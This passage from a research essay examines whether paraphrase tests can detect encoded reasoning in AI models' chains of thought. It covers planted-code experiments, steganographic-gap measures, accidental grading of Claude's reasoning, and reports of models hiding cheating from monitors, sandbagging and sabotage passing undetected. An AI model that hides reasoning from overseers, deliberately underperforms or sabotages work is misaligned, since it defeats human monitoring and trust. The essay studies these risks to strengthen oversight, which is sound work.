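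This was an easy case for the measure, because the code was fixed and the prompt explained it to the model. We also can't tell from a difference between average scores how often the measure would detect a code in a single unfamiliar model. But the experiment does show that ordinary paraphrasing can noticeably disrupt a model that depends on a simple surface code.

Anwar and colleagues got less reassuring results with a prompt adapted from the one Roger used on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to summarise loan applications and encode the applicant's nationality in the summary. They also trained it to accept or reject the application from the summary alone. Nationality determined the correct decision, and a reader who knew only the applicant's finances would be right about 70% of the time.

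The researchers planted six codes, one at a time. Two were in layout, two in wording and two in meaning. For each code, the base model then reworded 1,000 summaries twice, once with the mild prompt adapted from Roger's and once with a harsh prompt that told it to disrupt every possible hidden channel. The table shows how often the trained model still made the correct decision, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

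| Planted code | Original summaries (%) | Mild rewording (%) | Harsh rewording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, first code | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Layout, second code | 100 | 96 | 74 |
| Wording, first code | 100 | 84 | 38 |
| Wording, second code | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| Meaning, first code | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Meaning, second code | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The mild paraphraser fully removed only one code. The harsh one damaged all four surface codes, but the score of 38% is below chance, which suggests that the rewording partly reversed the code. Inverting those decisions would give the right answer 62% of the time, and a new copy trained on the reworded summaries could learn to do the same.

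Harsh rewording also damaged the content. A language model compared sampled paraphrases with the originals and rated 16% of the harsh ones as degraded, versus 3% of the mild ones. In one case, annual expenses became monthly expenses, a twelvefold error.

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that these codes were explicitly taught, and that a code that emerged during reinforcement learning might be noisier and easier to break. They also used a different paraphraser and type of text than Anthropic did. So the experiment shows that a prompt like Roger's can leave surface codes intact, but not that this happened with Claude. The premise is safer for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, because the paraphraser used in their tests copied less of the original text.

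### Codes carried by meaning

Even a perfect paraphraser would preserve a code carried by a text's meaning rather than its wording. Both paraphrasers left the two planted codes of this kind almost intact, although 68% to 83% of the word pairs in the heavily reworded summaries were new.

Roger concedes that his test would miss such codes. He guesses that they are about as rare as surface codes, in which case evidence against surface codes is also indirect evidence against them. One reason to agree is that both kinds require the same unusual skill of writing a signal at one point in a trace and using it at another. One reason to doubt his guess is the argument, from the comments on Ray's post, that training changes a model's choice of ideas more easily than its grammar.

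Mathematics probably leaves less room for a meaning-level code than loan summaries do, since the writer of a summary can choose which facts to stress. Anwar and colleagues point out that a mathematical trace still involves choices, such as which approach to try first. But a model that tried a poor method first, just to leave itself a signal, would use up some of its reasoning on that method.

Sheffield and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a model reasons with the meanings of its words but has secretly reinterpreted those meanings. They think a model would have difficulty finding such a sophisticated system by chance.

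A monitor may also be able to read information that survives a paraphrase. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to convey loan decisions through the tone of its summaries. The trained model then made the right decision 88% of the time, but so did the base model, without this training. The signal would survive a paraphrase that kept the tone, but it was not hidden from other models.

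### Whether the copy learned the code

Equal scores would mean little if the copy trained on the original traces had never learned the code.

Fine-tuning can fail in this way. Roger and Greenblatt fine-tuned GPT-3.5 six times on 2,000 demonstrations of a very simple code, and in two of the six runs it did not learn to use the code accurately. The model trained by Anwar and colleagues learned all six of its codes perfectly, but they had trained it separately to write and to read each code. The copies of Claude had no such training. They would have had to learn from finished traces that some small feature of the text affected what came later.

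Roger replies that the copy trained on the original traces performed nearly as well as the reasoning model itself, which limits how much of any code the copy could have missed.

This reply assumes that the copy did not otherwise make up for the missing part. It might have had an advantage, because Roger trained it only on traces that led to correct answers and left out the reasoning model's incorrect ones. But that advantage would have to be worth about as much accuracy as the missing part of the code. And if a base model could gain that accuracy by reasoning in plain language, reinforcement learning would have been less likely to produce a code.

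### Whether rewording helped in another way

Paraphrasing can make text easier to learn from, and this benefit could hide the effect of losing encoded reasoning. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models on worked solutions to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. The models did better when trained on human solutions that a language model had paraphrased than when trained on the originals.

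Their explanation is that the paraphrases were closer to text the trained model would have produced itself. In a related comparison, they replaced human solutions with new ones from a stronger model. The best accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 17% to 23% for Gemma 2 2B and from 19% to 23% for Llama 3.1 8B. The new solutions differ from the human ones in more than style, but this suggests that familiar text could raise accuracy by several points.

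Anthropic's original traces came from a model built on the same base model as the copies. The copies probably found the traces familiar already, so rewording was more likely to make them less familiar than more. Rewording could still have helped if long reinforcement learning had given the traces an unusual style, since Roger had asked the paraphraser for plain English and common formatting.

Roger's weaker base models provide a partial check. If they were too weak to learn a code, any difference between their two copies must have come from the other effects of rewording. The copies scored about the same, so those effects were probably small, at least for the weaker models.

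A hidden benefit would also have to cancel a hidden loss almost exactly in all four of Anthropic's tests. This is quite possible in one test, but much less likely in all four.

### How large a code could still be

Roger's limit of about 7 points on what a code could have contributed assumes that rewording destroyed at least 20% of it. If a code contributes $c$ points of accuracy and rewording removes a share $r$ of that contribution, the gap $g$ between the copies is $rc$. Therefore

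$$c = \frac{g}{r} \le \frac{g}{0.2} = 5g$$

A gap of about 1.4 points gives the limit of 7, out of a benefit of more than 50.

This calculation takes for granted that the copy learned the whole code and that rewording had no other benefit. We can relax both assumptions. Let $s$ be the share of the code's contribution that the copy learned, and $b$ the number of points that rewording added for other reasons. Then

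$$g = src - b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{g + b}{sr}$$

The table applies this to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to Mythos Preview, where the gap was about 0.2 points and the benefit of reasoning was about 70 points. Each row changes only what is listed in it.

| Assumption | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: largest contribution (points) | Mythos Preview: largest contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Roger's assumptions | 7 | 1 |
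| The copy learned only half of the code | 14 | 2 |
| Rewording also added 2 points | 17 | 11 |
| Rewording removed only 5% of the code | 28 | 4 |
| The copy learned half, and rewording added 2 points | 34 | 22 |

Some of these cases conflict with Roger's report that the copy nearly matched the reasoning model. If a code had contributed 14 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score and the copy had learned half of it, the copy should have scored 7 points below the reasoning model. If the code had contributed 34 points, the copy should have scored 17 points lower.

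The assumption about how much paraphrasing removes is harder to defend. In the loan experiment, the mild paraphraser removed at least 20% of the advantage over guessing for only two of the six codes, both of which relied on wording. The harsh paraphraser did so for all four surface codes but for neither of the meaning-level codes. Roger's 20% may well be a cautious estimate for a typical surface code, but paraphrasing isn't guaranteed to remove that much.

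The calculation also multiplies sampling error by five. With a standard error of about 1.4 points, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for Roger's gap would be about 4.2 points, so a code could have contributed up to 21 points, or two-fifths of the benefit of reasoning. This is probably too pessimistic, since both copies answered the same questions. Still, the 7-point limit accounts for incomplete removal of the code but not for sampling error.

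For Mythos Preview, the best estimate is that the code contributed either 1 point or nothing, depending on which copy scored higher. If a true gap of 3 points fell within Anthropic's confidence intervals, a code could have contributed 15 of the 70 points, or about a fifth.

The calculation works when a code stores its information in one place, but it fails completely for a redundant code, which stores the same information in several places. Suppose a code identifies which of two equally likely answers is right, and so raises the model's accuracy from 50% to 100%. If the information is in one place and rewording erases it in 20% of traces, the model has to guess in those traces, and its accuracy falls to 90%. Multiplying this 10-point drop by five gives 50 points, the code's true contribution.

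Suppose the information is in five places, any one of which is enough, and rewording erases each with an independent chance of 20%. All five disappear in only 0.032% of traces ($0.2^5 = 0.00032$), so accuracy falls by 0.016 points. Multiplying that drop by five gives 0.08 points, although the code still contributes 50. The error arises because erasing 20% of the places where a code appears does not remove 20% of its usefulness.

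A real paraphraser would not erase each place independently. One that standardises wording would treat similar phrases alike, so it might remove all five at once. To survive, the code would have to take several different forms, which would be harder for a model to learn. Ordinary training also does little to encourage spare copies, because nothing rewrites the model's trace while it works. But a habit of style that runs through a whole trace could repeat the same information by accident.

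### Whether either result can be explained away

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the training test is a poor way to look for encoded reasoning, because either outcome has more than one possible explanation. Scores may stay equal because a code survived the rewording, or fall because the paraphraser damaged the content.

Damaged content can explain only limited losses in accuracy. In their own experiment, a model that had not been taught any of the codes judged 2,000 uncoded summaries. Its accuracy was 69% on the originals, 67% after mild rewording and 66% after harsh rewording. Harsh rewording of the four surface codes lowered accuracy by 26 to 62 points. Damaged content could therefore explain a loss of a few points in that experiment, but not a loss of 30. The losses may be larger in mathematics, where one altered step can spoil a whole solution, but researchers can check the paraphrases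 for such errors.

Their objection to reading much into equal scores is stronger. A code that survives rewording leaves the scores equal, and for meaning-level codes a better paraphraser cannot change that. For surface codes, researchers could repeat the test with several very different paraphrasers. They could also plant a code of known strength in a model and run the whole procedure to find out how strong a code must be before the scores differ. The loan experiment covers only part of this, because it measured how well a model that already knew the code could read reworded summaries, and the researchers did not train new copies on those summaries.

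In place of rewording, Anwar and colleagues propose comparing how much the same text helps two models. The receiver is the model that may know a code, and the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not. They call the difference the steganographic gap:

$$\Delta = (R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}) - (S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}})$$

Here $R$ and $S$ are the accuracies of the receiver and the sentinel, each measured with and without the text. If a trace raises the receiver's accuracy from 30% to 90% and the sentinel's from 30% to 70%, the gap is 20 points, so a third of the receiver's 60-point benefit is unavailable to the sentinel.

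All six planted codes produced gaps of 27 to 52 points. The two meaning-level codes still had gaps of 42 and 30 points after harsh rewording, so this method can find codes that a paraphrase test must miss.

But a steganographic gap can also have more than one explanation. With one of the layout codes, the sentinel was right only 48% of the time, even though it should have reached about 70% using the applicants' finances. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%. Much of what looked like hidden information was therefore an effect of the unfamiliar style. A gap can also appear because the sentinel is less capable. For a leading reasoning model, it may be hard to find a sentinel that is equally capable and certain not to share the model's code.

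### Other tasks and rare uses

A test of average accuracy can't rule out a code that a model uses only rarely. If a model needed a code on one problem in a thousand, removing it would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too little for any of these tests to detect. Such a code would hardly affect the model's mathematical ability, but it could matter a great deal if the model used it to plan something harmful.

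Scoring only the answers may also miss hidden information that has nothing to do with them. Anwar and colleagues demonstrated this by disguising the words in a set of traces while leaving the numbers readable. A sentinel could still use the traces to answer the questions about as well as before. But disguising the words made a large difference when the sentinel had to say whether a trace contained a remark about being under evaluation.

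The training test has this limitation because it scores the same kind of problem that the original model was solving. Anthropic's argument for extending the mathematics result to other tasks does not remove the limitation, because it does not cover reasoning that a model would benefit from concealing. Of the four premises, this one has the least direct evidence.

### Rewording at every step

Sheffield and colleagues discuss a stricter standard called paraphrase invariance. A model meets it if its performance and behaviour stay about the same when a paraphraser rewrites the whole trace after every step, or every few steps. This is broader than an accuracy test because a change in behaviour would count even if the model's answers stayed correct.

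They also imagine a more aggressive paraphraser than those in the published tests, one that would remove anything without a clear meaning to a human reader. For instance, if a trace contained a 20-digit number that didn't come from anything earlier in the text, the paraphraser could replace it with another random number.

The frequency of the rewording matters because, if the gap between rewrites is too long, the model can carry out several steps of hidden reasoning and then state the result in plain language. The next paraphrase would erase the hidden steps but keep their result. Frequent rewording also leaves less space for a redundant code, because the spare copies have to fit between one rewrite and the next.

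This standard applies to the model that may have developed the code, so it avoids the question of whether a new copy learned it. The other problems remain, because a paraphraser that corrected mistakes could hide a loss of accuracy, and a code carried by meaning rather than wording would survive. Sheffield and colleagues note that someone could even train a system to store arbitrary data in sentences that withstand rewording. That system would pass the test, although its text had nothing to do with its reasoning.

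A model could also fail for harmless reasons, as several did when von Recum and colleagues' paraphraser removed their expressions of doubt. Sheffield and colleagues say it is unclear how far current models meet the standard. They see the Mythos Preview result as evidence that models can tolerate some rewording after suitable training, but note that it came from a different kind of experiment. They recommend that AI companies measure paraphrase invariance, but don't include it in their definition of opaque reasoning, partly because nobody can evaluate it before a model is trained.

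Using the method in everyday operation would require a lot of extra computation. A model normally stores its computations on earlier text so that it doesn't have to repeat them for each new token, and rewriting that text makes the stored results useless. Choosing a paraphraser is also difficult, because a strong one, such as another copy of the same model, might deliberately preserve a code if both copies had the same harmful aims.

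Constant rewording would still not rule out a rare but serious use of a code, such as a single attempt by a model to copy its own weights out of the developer's computers. Sheffield and colleagues think rewording would be more useful against harm that requires repeated careful planning, such as when a model has to sabotage many research papers to do real damage. Developers could run a sample of the work with and without rewording and look for substantial differences in the results. If the sabotage depended on hidden reasoning, it should be less effective in the reworded runs.

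## Absent altogether, or absent under current training?

If the Claude models did solve mathematics problems without encoded reasoning, that could be a lasting fact about language models, or it could depend on how developers have trained them so far.

The absence of encoded reasoning may be lasting, either because plain language already works as well as a code would or because a code is too hard for a model to invent and then read back. It may instead be conditional, meaning that models could reason in a code but training has given them too little incentive to learn one.

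The two views predict different results when training changes. If the absence is lasting, the two copies in a train-on-paraphrase test should keep getting similar scores. A model under pressure not to write down some step would skip the step and do worse on problems that require it. If the absence is conditional, enough pressure of the right kind should make the copies' scores differ while the original model still solves the problems. All four of Anthropic's results fit both views.

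Liu et al. and Anwar et al. taught codes to open models, so a model can use a code it has been taught. It is still uncertain whether a model would find one by itself during training.

### Three pressures that could produce a code

If a developer rewards correct answers and ignores the trace, a code could begin by accident when some choice of wording reflects a useful result and the model's later steps respond to it. The code would spread only if it worked better than plain language, which the model already knows well.

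Training can also grade the text of the trace, for example with a preference model that scores it or a monitor that subtracts reward when it detects objectionable content. If the model needs an objectionable step to reach the answer, it earns more reward by keeping the step but disguising it.

The remaining pressure comes from limits on length. A code that packs several results into a few words leaves room for more reasoning, but a model can also save space by reasoning less. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists reasoning less among the ways reinforcement learning could make traces less informative. It also lists random drift, in which noise in training changes the text although nothing rewards the change.

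A simple sum shows how much depends on the pressure. Let the average reward be

$$R = A - P - cL$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $P$ is the average penalty on the text, $L$ is the length of the trace in thousands of tokens, and $c$ is the cost per thousand tokens. In this invented example, a model can write a certain step plainly, leave it out, or encode it.

| Treatment of the step | Accuracy (%) | Length (thousand tokens) | Reward for answers alone | Reward with a penalty of 0.3 for the plain step | Reward with a cost of 0.1 per thousand tokens |
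|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written plainly | 90 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Left out | 40 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Encoded | 80 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

When the reward depends only on the answer, the plain trace gets the highest reward, even though this model could use the code fairly well. Under either of the other pressures, the code does. The same model can therefore gain nothing from encoded reasoning under one kind of training and benefit from it under another.

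If models were unable to use a code well, that would be a stronger reason to expect codes to stay absent. If the model in the example could reach only 35% accuracy with a code, it would always get more reward by leaving the step out, regardless of the penalty or how much length reduces the reward.

The sum also leaves out how hard the code is to discover. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces occasionally. If a model never writes a signal and responds to it within one trace, it never receives the higher reward, and training cannot reinforce the code in the bottom row.

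### What the tested models had faced

Developers publish little about how they train their models, so many of the entries in the next table are unknown.

The 2023 model had no reinforcement learning on long reasoning, so its result can't show whether rewarding correct answers leads to coded reasoning. The same is true of the results for Llama 2 and the other prompted models. The 2023 model's output had been graded to some extent, however. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on the safety value of readable reasoning, points out that a prompted model's reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output.

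The R1-Distill models learned to imitate reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, so they could have copied the effects of its training. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) write in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* that DeepSeek has rewarded coherent reasoning as well as final results.

| Model | Reward for correct answers after long reasoning | Grading of the trace | Pressure on length |
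|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 model with 175 billion parameters | No | Yes, as part of its ordinary replies | Possibly, but weak |
| R1-Distill models | Only through the traces they imitated | Possibly, through the traces they imitated | Unknown |
| QwQ 32B | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Yes | Only for repetition and format | Yes, through the reward |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early checkpoint | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
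| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes, by accident | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes, by accident, in at most about 8% of episodes | Unknown |

The paraphrase results are most informative about training that rewards correct answers. Four Claude models were trained this way on mathematics, and none showed a clear sign of depending on a code in the surface wording of its mathematical reasoning. The results offer much less evidence about rewards that depend on length. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had a reward for accuracy that also depended on the length of the response, according to Microsoft's technical report. Rewording hardly lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics, but no model in the table is known to have trained under a tight length limit.

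### The accidental grading of Claude's reasoning

The entries for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview need more explanation because they initially seem to show that these models developed no code despite pressure on their traces.

In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that it does not train models against monitoring of their reasoning, with two exceptions. It used tools that could read the reasoning traces to filter some of the fine-tuning transcripts. A technical error also gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and technical tasks. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

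Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other incidents. An earlier error exposed Opus 4.6's traces to grading in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's traces could also be graded, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

Exposing the trace to the reward system does not necessarily change the reward. A program that only compares the final answer with a reference gives the same reward whatever the trace contains. A preference model that receives the trace may well score the response differently because of it, and Anthropic says that preference models received the reasoning in some cases. The 8% is therefore an upper bound on the share of episodes in which the trace affected the reward through this error, and the true share may be much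 smaller.

The paraphrase tests were also poorly suited to detecting any effect. Anthropic ran them on mathematics without tools, while two of the three affected areas were computer use and office work. A code learned in those areas would show up only if the model also used it in mathematics. For Opus 4.6, the late exposures may also have come after the checkpoint that supplied the test's traces.

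Training pressure can also affect a model's reasoning indirectly. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from even earlier ones. Anthropic says this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, and calls this the main indirect incentive it knows of. Redwood Research similarly warns that a later model could inherit obfuscated reasoning from the traces it is initially trained on.

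Its post also suggests that, even without accidents in training, rewarding a well-presented final reply may change a model's reasoning if the model does not clearly separate the two. The post offers this as a guess about why Claude models seem to reveal less in their reasoning traces than OpenAI's models do, and treats the accidents as a smaller cause.

Anthropic says it does not know whether the technical error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. In the system card, Anthropic is moderately confident that the model cannot keep secrets well enough to escape detection in its alignment tests, and adds that the inadvertent influence on the model's reasoning may be part of the reason. This is hard to interpret because one would expect the opposite, since a model has more to gain from leaving things out when graders can see its reasoning.

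### How well models control their own traces

A model that cannot control its wording would have trouble using a code consistently. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measured this control with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase, avoiding certain words, or adding a given word to every sentence.

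Only 0.1% to 15.4% of traces followed the instruction, depending on which of the 13 reasoning models was tested. The models usually interpreted the instruction correctly, and their traces often included remarks that they were failing to follow it, but the failures continued. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores slightly. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that would improve control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

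This is some evidence that the absence would last, but following the instructions takes more control than using a code would, since a code might need only one well-placed choice. A single capital letter can break an instruction to reason in lowercase. A model with a 99% chance of obeying in each sentence would get through a 300-sentence trace without a slip only about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). This accumulating chance of a slip may also help explain why control fell when models reasoned for longer.

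Following an instruction also differs from having a trained habit. A person may pick up an accent over years without trying and still be unable to change it on request. The control score of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. The model became worse at shaping its traces on request, but training may still have been shaping them.

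OpenAI acknowledges that it does not know why control is low or whether it will stay low. It also says that monitoring could become less reliable for other reasons, including direct pressure on the traces.

In a related test, Anthropic gives a model a password, tells it never to reveal the password even in its reasoning, and has another model try to extract it over a conversation. Opus 4.6 kept the password secret longest, but no model kept it secret reliably in long conversations. Keeping a word out of a trace is a different skill from encoding it, but a model needs both to hide a reasoning step.

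### GPT-6 Astra

Results from a newer model weaken the argument from poor control. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast, a news site, puts the scores at 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. If those figures are right and comparable with the earlier study's, Sol scored close to the best of that study's 13 models, and Astra scored almost four times as high.

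Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor, so a monitor reading it can predict less about the model's behaviour. In the system card, OpenAI calls the change a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

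Even so, OpenAI says it has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It takes this as a sign that evasion may be a risk mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. The published overview does not mention a paraphrase test, so OpenAI's statement should not count as another paraphrase result.

The cause may be the network's design rather than rewards or penalties. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes its intermediate results through some of the same layers again before producing the next token. This allows more computation between written words. Several safety researchers told Fortune they were alarmed, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and take it further. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

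A design that lets a model take more reasoning steps without writing them down could make encoded reasoning less useful, because fewer results would have to pass through the text. Paraphrasing the model's chain of thought might then leave its score unchanged even as people learned less and less from reading it. Researchers would have to check how much the written reasoning still contributed before treating equal scores as reassuring.

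### What models do when training penalises their reasoning

The strongest evidence for conditional absence comes from experiments that applied pressure to traces on purpose.

In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Before they penalized its reasoning, the traces often contained an explicit intention to cheat, and a second model that read them detected the cheating. The researchers then lowered the reward whenever this monitor flagged the reasoning. The model cheated somewhat less and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating.

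This shows that a penalty can remove a thought from the text without removing the behaviour. It does not show whether the model encoded its plan in the wording of the trace or planned the cheating silently, which is possible because deciding to skip a test takes little reasoning. Rewording the trace would affect the cheating only in the first case.

Skaf and colleagues penalised particular strings in reasoning that models needed to solve their task. The models replaced those strings with others and kept solving the task the same way. When the penalised strings belonged to a wider class, the models also learned to replace strings from that class that had not appeared in training. Further checks indicated that the models relied on the replacements to solve the task, so the information still passed through the text.

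This result is direct evidence that a model can discover a code for itself, since nobody showed these models a code and their only incentive was the reward. But the experiment is still far from the conditions in which developers train leading models. A model can easily avoid a penalty on particular strings by changing the strings, whereas a capable monitor might recognise the replacements and penalise them too. A model would need a much subtler code to evade such a monitor, and changing its method or abandoning the step might be easier.

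The difference between these experiments also suggests when to expect a code. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* distinguishes tasks where a model has to write out its reasoning from tasks where it only tends to. Redwood Research guesses that training against traces mostly changes the tendency. If a model doesn't need to write a penalised step, it will probably stop writing it. Training would favour a code only for steps the model needs to write, and mathematics contains many such steps that nobody wants to penalise.

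The penalty experiments and the studies of control and monitoring show that reasoning text can change under pressure. They are not paraphrase tests, so they do not measure how much accuracy a model would lose if somebody reworded the changed text.

### Strange text that nobody asked for

Rewarding a model for correct answers can change the text of its reasoning trace even when nobody grades the trace. Several open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, sometimes write nearly nonsensical passages that mix languages and unrelated words before returning to clear prose for the answer. The ordinary model that DeepSeek built R1 from almost never does this, so reinforcement learning is the likely cause.

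QwQ makes more mistakes when it has to answer from only the part of its trace before the text becomes hard to read. This suggests that the hard-to-read passages help it, but the cut also removes everything after that point, including any readable reasoning and the forward passes that went with it.

Over many attempts at the same questions, QwQ was right about as often with readable traces as with unreadable ones. If the strange text were an efficient private language, QwQ should have done better when it used more of it. The text may instead be a by-product that training never removed, or it may prompt the model to continue without containing any result. Neither explanation requires the text to encode reasoning that helps QwQ solve more problems. The comparison is only a correlation, though, and QwQ may write more strange text on attempts that are going badly, which could hide a benefit.

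Claude models did not write such passages in the same comparison, although the later Mythos 5 has denser reasoning with more jargon, according to its system card.

### Whether a code would appear gradually

Anthropic's argument that its results also hold for the finished models depends on its assumption that encoded reasoning would emerge gradually.

The only long-run measurements among these studies are of a different property, how easy a model is to monitor. OpenAI tracked this in two of its leading models during reinforcement learning, using 13 kinds of evaluation. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, which suggests that large training runs can proceed without sudden changes in how much traces reveal. OpenAI notes that it studied only two runs, and that much larger runs might behave differently.

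Other behaviours have spread quickly during training. In the training run described in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, the model discovered two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all of its training environments. Each caused a sharp spike in the cheating rate, which fell only after staff fixed the underlying fault. A code should be harder to discover than a loophole, but once a model found a code that worked, rewards could strengthen it in the same way.

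Steady growth would not be enough to justify Anthropic's assumption either. Suppose a model uses a code in 1% of its traces at a checkpoint three-quarters of the way through training, and that this share doubles with every further 5% of the training. After five doublings, the model uses the code in 32% of its traces at the end of training. If the code makes the difference between a right and a wrong answer in one in five of those traces, removing it would lower accuracy by 0.2 percentage points at the checkpoint and 6.4 points at the end. A test at the checkpoint would almost certainly miss the effect.

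The assumption helps only if a code would grow slowly enough to be visible by the time Anthropic took its traces. A single test cannot measure the rate of change, but a second test at an earlier or later checkpoint would give some indication of it.

### An experiment that could distinguish the two explanations

The most direct approach would be to repeat the train-on-paraphrase test at several points during reinforcement learning runs that differ only in what they reward or penalize. Researchers would start each run from the same base model and use the same problems. One run would reward only correct answers, another would add a penalty for writing down a certain kind of step, and a third would instead add a penalty for length.

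Each test needs two trained copies of the base model, so three runs with five checkpoints each would require 30 copies. Training them would be expensive for a leading model but possible for a small open one.

The penalised step should be harmless, so that the model's other safety training does not interfere. The model should also need to write the step, because otherwise it can avoid the penalty by doing the step without writing it. The base model should not have been trained on traces from earlier reasoning models, because those traces could carry over the effects of other pressures.

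Researchers would need to confirm that the runs differ only as intended. To test whether a run accidentally grades the trace, Redwood Research suggests altering the trace, leaving the rest of the episode unchanged, and seeing whether the reward changes. The reward should not change in the run that rewards only answers.

The gap between the two copies has to be read together with the accuracy of the model under pressure.

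| Result after adding a penalty | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model still writes the step plainly | The penalty was too weak |
| Accuracy falls and the copies score alike | The model dropped the step |
| Accuracy holds and the copy trained on paraphrases scores lower | The model developed a surface code |
| Accuracy holds and the copies score alike | The model found another method, worked silently, or used a code that the test missed |

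If a surface code appeared only under the penalty, that would be strong evidence that such codes are absent only under current training. Repeated falls in accuracy with no gap, under penalties of several strengths, would favour the view that they are absent altogether. The result in the last row would settle little without further tests, such as replacing the trace with filler to check for silent computation.

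The experiment would also need many questions. With 1,500 questions and accuracy near 80%, each score has a standard error of about 1 point. Comparing the gap in one run with the gap in another involves four scores, so if their errors are independent, the comparison has a standard error of about 2 points. Only a difference of about 4 points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Using the same questions throughout would probably reduce the error.

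Differences between training runs add to the uncertainty. OpenAI trained a family of models to study monitorability, with one run for each size. One model did not fit the trend, and OpenAI could not tell whether this was chance. A paraphrase experiment would therefore need several training runs per condition.

To use less computation, researchers could first calculate Liu and colleagues' probability score, which requires no new training, at many checkpoints. They could then run the full test only at checkpoints where the score began to change. A change in style can also lower the score, so it would only help them choose which checkpoints to test.

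Published studies contain parts of this design. OpenAI has tracked monitorability during training and compared training with and without a penalty on traces. Skaf and colleagues applied a penalty and checked that the model relied on the altered text. Anthropic has trained copies of four models on paraphrases, but those models differ in size, data and training, so a difference between their results could not be attributed to any one pressure.
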